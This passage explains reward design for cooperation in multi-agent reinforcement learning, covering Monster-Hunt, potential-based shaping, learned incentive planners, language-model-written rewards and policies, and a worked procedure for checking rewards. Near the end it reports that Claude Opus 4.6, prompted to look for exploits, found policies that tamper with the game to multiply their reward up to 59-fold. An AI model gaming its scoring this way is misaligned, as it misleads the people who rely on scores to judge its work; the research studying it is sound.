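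For ten runs, the correction lowers the guarantee only from 99.4% to 99.1%. The first success takes fewer than three runs on average, compared with about 5,200 with the original payoffs at $S=-100$.

Fine-tuning has no such guarantee. At $S=-100$ the threshold is 0.99, so a pair that explores in a few percent of rounds could go back to defecting once the original payoffs are restored. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, fine-tuning would undo cooperation even without exploration, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the original game.

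### Monster-Hunt

Tang and colleagues tested the full method on Monster-Hunt, the stag board with a monster in place of the stag and apples in place of the plants. The weights are 5 for a joint catch, 2 for an apple, and −2 for meeting the monster alone. The single-encounter threshold is $4/7$, or about 0.57, so foraging is risk-dominant.

They compared their method with six others, using three seeds each. Ordinary policy-gradient training missed the best hunting strategy, as did three methods that reward novelty or diversity. Another method trained just as many pairs on the original rewards and kept the best. It also missed the strategy, which suggests that the altered rewards, not the extra attempts, made the difference. Sharing rewards equally failed too. It lowers the threshold to 0.29, which is still about seven times the 4% chance that a randomly moving partner is on the monster's square.

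Reward randomisation found the best strategy every time, but no single set of weights was always the best to start from. With [5, 0, 0], the agents went to a corner together and waited for the monster. With [5, 0, 2], they usually did the same, but in some runs they met first and walked towards the monster side by side, which catches it more often. Fine-tuning on the true weights always led to this second strategy.

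All these helpful weights make apples worthless and remove the penalty for meeting the monster alone. Even [5, 0, 5] reliably produced strong cooperation, although it rewards a lone catch as much as a joint one. This is probably because the monster reappears elsewhere after each catch, so an agent that isn't on the monster's square when its partner catches it gets nothing. Both agents therefore have reason to stay close to the monster, and so to each other.

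The discarded pairs can also be used to train an agent to recognise its partner's strategy, which makes hunting less risky. Tang and colleagues trained one more agent against a mixture of hunters and foragers, then tested it with new partners. It averaged about 21 joint catches and 3 apples with a cooperative hunter, and about 3 joint catches and 14 apples with a partner that only ate apples.

The method needs a short list of events to reweight. With only three weights, a random draw makes the apple the least valuable event one time in three. When it does, hunting is the better choice in a single encounter, whatever the partner does. On the board, the joint catch must also have a positive weight, or agents will avoid the monster. A game with dozens of events might need many more draws.

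### Bonuses that preserve the equilibria

Random rewards can create equilibria that the original game does not have, and fine-tuning has to remove them. Potential-based shaping avoids this because it preserves the Nash equilibria. It adds a bonus of $\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ for moving from state $s$ to $s'$, where $\phi$ is the potential of a state. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems* that the equilibria are preserved regardless of how many agents receive the bonus. If the game ends, $\phi$ must be zero in the final state, or the agent keeps a bonus that depends on where it finished.

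They also proved that a Q-learner with this bonus makes the same choices as one without the bonus whose initial estimates for every action in state $s$ are higher by $\phi(s)$. The bonus therefore works like an initial estimate of which states are good. A single learner with a wrong estimate takes some time to correct it. With several learners, the initial estimates affect what each agent tries first and therefore what the others learn, so they can determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

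Devlin and Kudenko tested this on a small game with shared rewards. The first agent chooses between a safe branch worth 9 and a risky one. On the risky branch, both agents get 10 if they pick the same action and lose 10 if they don't. The risky branch is worth choosing only if they match more than 95% of the time. They trained 100 pairs of Q-learners under each of four conditions:

| Bonus | Result |
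|---|---|
| None | 72% of pairs learned to take the risky branch and match |
| High potential for matching | 100% learned to take the risky branch and match |
| High potential for mismatching | 0% did so; they learned to take the safe branch |
| 30 points for mismatching, with no potential | they learned to mismatch |

In the third row, shaping with a bad potential cut learning time from about 29,000 episodes to about 10,000, but it led every pair to the worse of the two kinds of equilibrium. It could not make the agents settle on mismatching, because mismatching was never an equilibrium. In the last row, a mismatch earned 20 points after the loss of 10, twice as much as a match, so the bonus created a new equilibrium.

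A designer could use shaping on the stag board by setting the potential to minus the distance between the agents. Moving from four squares apart to three then earns $0.99\times(-3)+4=1.03$ points, and moving back to four loses 0.96. Agents would spend more time together and catch the stag by accident more often. A potential based on the distance to the nearest plant looks just as sensible, but would encourage foraging.

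Shaping cannot help in a one-step game because every action leads from the same starting state to the end and so earns the same bonus. It also cannot make mutual cooperation stable in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### A planner that learns which payments to make

A third approach is to let another agent learn the rewards. Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), in *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, added a planning agent that watches two players and gives each an extra reward or punishment after every round. The planning agent tries to raise $V$, the players' total payoff from the game, excluding these extras.

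The extras affect $V$ only by changing what the players learn. The planner therefore predicts each player's next policy update, $\Delta\theta_i$, and adjusts its payments to increase

$$V(\theta_1+\Delta\theta_1,\ \theta_2+\Delta\theta_2).$$

Baumann and colleagues limited the extra reward or punishment to 3 points per player per round and slightly lowered the planner's objective for using it. They tested three games with $R=3$ and $P=1$. Each player initially cooperated 25% of the time. The table gives the probability of mutual cooperation, averaged over ten runs.

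| | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| S and T | 0 and 4 | 2 and 3.5 | 0 and 2 |
| After 4,000 episodes without a planner | 0.004% | 3.7% | 0.004% |
| After 4,000 episodes with a planner | 98.7% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| 4,000 episodes after the planner stopped | 0.48% | 53.8% | 99.6% |
| Average extra reward per round | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

As with fines used only in training, cooperation lasted reliably only in the Stag Hunt, where cooperation is an equilibrium even without the payments. Greed is half as large in Chicken as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and some Chicken pairs may still have been moving away from cooperation when the experiment ended.

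The planner at first rewarded cooperation. Once the players cooperated most of the time, it switched to punishing defection, which by then required smaller incentives overall, and the incentives it gave fell towards zero.

In another version, the planner could only move points from one player to the other. Mutual cooperation in the Stag Hunt then averaged 69.2%, with a standard deviation of 45.3 points, which is consistent with seven runs near 99% and three near zero. Baumann and colleagues suggest that redistribution works poorly here because it cannot make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less attractive. But a transfer of $t$ points from a defector to a cooperator lowers the threshold to $(1-t)/2$, so any transfer above half a point would have been enough to favor cooperation at the start. The planner may have learned this too late in the failed runs, since transfers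 have little effect once both players almost always defect.

The main results also depend on the planner using the players' exact expected payoffs. When it estimated them from play instead, its payments were four to eleven times as large, and cooperation fell to 61% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 52% in Chicken.

### Later work on learned incentives

Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024), in *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, applied this idea to a grid world. Their planner, called a principal, offers agents non-negative payments that depend on outcomes, and tries to raise total welfare with the smallest possible payments. They tested it on a 7×7 coin game in which agents get five times as much reward for a coin of their own colour as for one of the other colour. After training, they tested the payments on agents whose learning the principal could not observe. A simpler hand-written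 rule with the same total payments produced much less welfare.

Independent learners may not learn to cooperate if the bonus for cooperating is as small as possible. Suppose the principal adds $b$ to each player's reward when both cooperate in the standard Prisoner's Dilemma. This reduces greed as much as a fine of $b$ for exploiting a cooperator, so the threshold is again $1/b$. A bonus of 1.1 makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium, but the threshold is then 0.91, and direct gradient ascent reaches cooperation from fewer than 2% of starting points.

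Altmann and colleagues also tested incentive methods on grids as all rewards rose steadily, jumped in steps, decayed or oscillated, with 20 runs per method. Agents that exchanged fixed tokens became less cooperative in nearly every case, and some ended up cooperating less than agents with no incentives. Cooperation stayed high with DRIVE, in which agents exchange differences between their rewards. It dipped only when the oscillation brought all rewards close to zero, and then recovered. But DRIVE relies on agents reporting their rewards honestly, and a false report can lead to a penalty for an agent that has done nothing wrong.

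Two other approaches start with less knowledge of the incentives. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) ranks recorded runs by how well the group withstood disruptions, then infers rewards that would favour the better runs. Agents trained with these rewards had fewer collapses, but the method assumes the designer can observe the full state and knows when disruptions occur. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026), a mediator first uses payments in test rounds to learn what the players want, then combines payments with recommendations to steer them towards the equilibrium it prefers.

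Language models can also write the rewards. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) gave GPT-6.1 Sol a reward program and measurements of the incentives the program creates. For one measurement, they replayed a recorded moment twice, once with an agent acting and once with it standing still, to check whether the reward was higher for the useful choice. The model revised the program, and a fixed learning algorithm trained agents on each revision. The researchers chose the final program only by how well agents did the actual task, then retrained agents on it with new random seeds. In all three games tested, the resulting rewards did better than rewards the same model wrote without the measurements.

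In the kitchen game Overcooked, who receives a bonus can matter as much as its size. In one layout, a counter separates two cooks, and one must pass ingredients to the other. The standard bonuses include 3 points for putting an ingredient in the pot, which go only to the cook who does it. The cook who supplied the ingredient gets nothing. The pair failed to learn to cooperate with these bonuses, but succeeded when both cooks shared the same bonuses equally.

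### Policies written by language models

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) used language models to write the policies themselves and asked what feedback helps them improve. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. Each wrote a program that controlled all ten agents in Gathering or Cleanup, then revised it three times. In one condition, the model saw only its previous program and the average reward per agent. In the other, it also saw four social measures:

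- efficiency, the group's reward per step
- equality of rewards between agents
- sustainability, how late in the episode agents were still collecting rewards
- peace, how many agents were active rather than tagged out

The instructions asked for high reward in both conditions and did not make the social measures a goal. The table gives the group's average reward per step over three runs, each tested on five seeds.

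| Game and model | First attempt | Reward only | Reward and social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering, Claude | 1.85 | 3.47 | 3.53 |
| Gathering, Gemini | 3.71 | 4.58 | 4.59 |
| Cleanup, Claude | −1.01 | 1.14 | 1.37 |
| Cleanup, Gemini | 0.45 | 1.79 | 2.75 |

The extra feedback made little difference in Gathering but raised the reward in Cleanup by 20% for Claude and 54% for Gemini. Gallego's explanation is that the reward in Cleanup can be low either because too few agents clean and apples stop growing, or because so many clean that the group loses more reward by cleaning than it gains in apples. The reward alone doesn't show which has happened, but too little cleaning lowers sustainability and too much lowers equality. Programs written with the extra feedback adjusted the number of cleaners to the amount of pollution, whereas those written without it used fixed cleaning roles.

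The results for the two kinds of feedback overlap in Cleanup, and there were only three runs, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The experiment also removes much of the dilemma, because all ten agents run the same program and none of them can defect while the others cooperate. A program that divides the cleaning well among the agents might do badly if one agent switched to a selfish program. Replacing one of the ten with an agent trained only on its own reward would test this.

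Gallego also found that policies can exploit automatic scoring. When he prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to look for exploits, it found five ways a policy could tamper with the game. Some multiplied the reward by up to 59 and also improved the social measures, so adding more measures does not make the scoring safe if the policy can alter the game that produces them.

### Checking a proposed set of rewards

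A designer who wants agents to hunt together on a 5×5 board might propose the Monster-Hunt values of 5 for a joint catch, 2 for an apple and −2 for meeting the monster alone.

The first step is to calculate the threshold. Here $R=5$, $S=-2$ and $T=P=2$, so

$$p^*=\frac{2-(-2)}{(5-2)+(2-(-2))}=\frac{4}{7}\approx 0.57.$$

Hunting is an equilibrium but not the risk-dominant one. To make it risk-dominant, the designer could raise the joint reward above 6, cut the penalty below 1 or make apples worth less than 1.5. The calculation should use the rewards the learning algorithm receives after any clipping.

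Next, the designer should let untrained agents play and count how often an agent that meets the monster is accompanied by another agent. If this happens in 40 of 1,000 meetings, the rate is 4%, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. At that rate, an agent loses an average of 1.72 points each time it meets the monster. Raising the joint reward would be a poor remedy, because the reward would have to reach 98 before the threshold fell to 4%. The table compares some other options.

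| Rewards | p* | Average reward for meeting the monster in random play | Reward for an apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| As proposed | 0.57 | −1.72 | 2 |
| Joint catch worth 8 | 0.40 | −1.60 | 2 |
| No penalty | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Apples worth 1 | 0.43 | −1.72 | 1 |
| No penalty and worthless apples | 0 | 0.20 | 0 |

The designer can then vary one value at a time and measure the share of pairs that learn to hunt. Raising the joint reward to 8 gives the same threshold as removing the penalty. If many more pairs hunt without the penalty than with the higher reward, the main obstacle is probably what agents experience in early play, not the threshold. In that case, it makes sense to train first with no penalty and worthless apples, then restore the proposed values.

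The number of pairs matters because most pairs learn either to hunt all the time or not at all. At the usual 95% confidence level, the true success rate could still be as high as 63% if three pairs all fail, but it is unlikely to be above about 7% if 40 pairs all fail.

The sweep should also produce some hunters and some foragers, and the designer can play them against each other under the proposed rewards to measure the empirical payoff matrix. Suppose the averages per episode are $R=50$, $S=4$, $T=30$ and $P=24$. Fear and the gain from joining a hunter are then both 20, so the measured threshold is 0.50 instead of 0.57. If each average could be off by 2 points, the threshold could be off by about 0.05, so the designer can't tell which equilibrium is risk-dominant. But $R$ is clearly above $T$, so trained hunters have a good chance of continuing to hunt under the proposed rewards. If $T$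 were higher than $R$, temporary rewards would not be enough, and the designer would have to change the permanent ones.

The chosen values then need testing with new seeds. If 13 settings all have a true success rate of 50% and the designer trains ten pairs on each, the best setting will appear to succeed about three quarters of the time by luck alone. Urgun and Gungor guard against this by fixing the rewards before retraining on new seeds.

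The last step is to repeat the test with a different map and algorithm. On a 10×10 board, a randomly moving partner is on the monster's square only 1% of the time, and walking to a meeting point takes longer, so both the agents' early experience and the measured payoffs will change. It is also useful to multiply all the rewards by ten. This leaves $p^*$ the same, so any change in the agents' behavior comes from the algorithm's settings.

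Pairing hunters from different runs is also a useful test. In Monster-Hunt, some pairs waited in a corner and others walked towards the monster together. If one hunter of each kind were paired, they might miss each other and meet the monster alone, even though both had learned to cooperate with their original partners.
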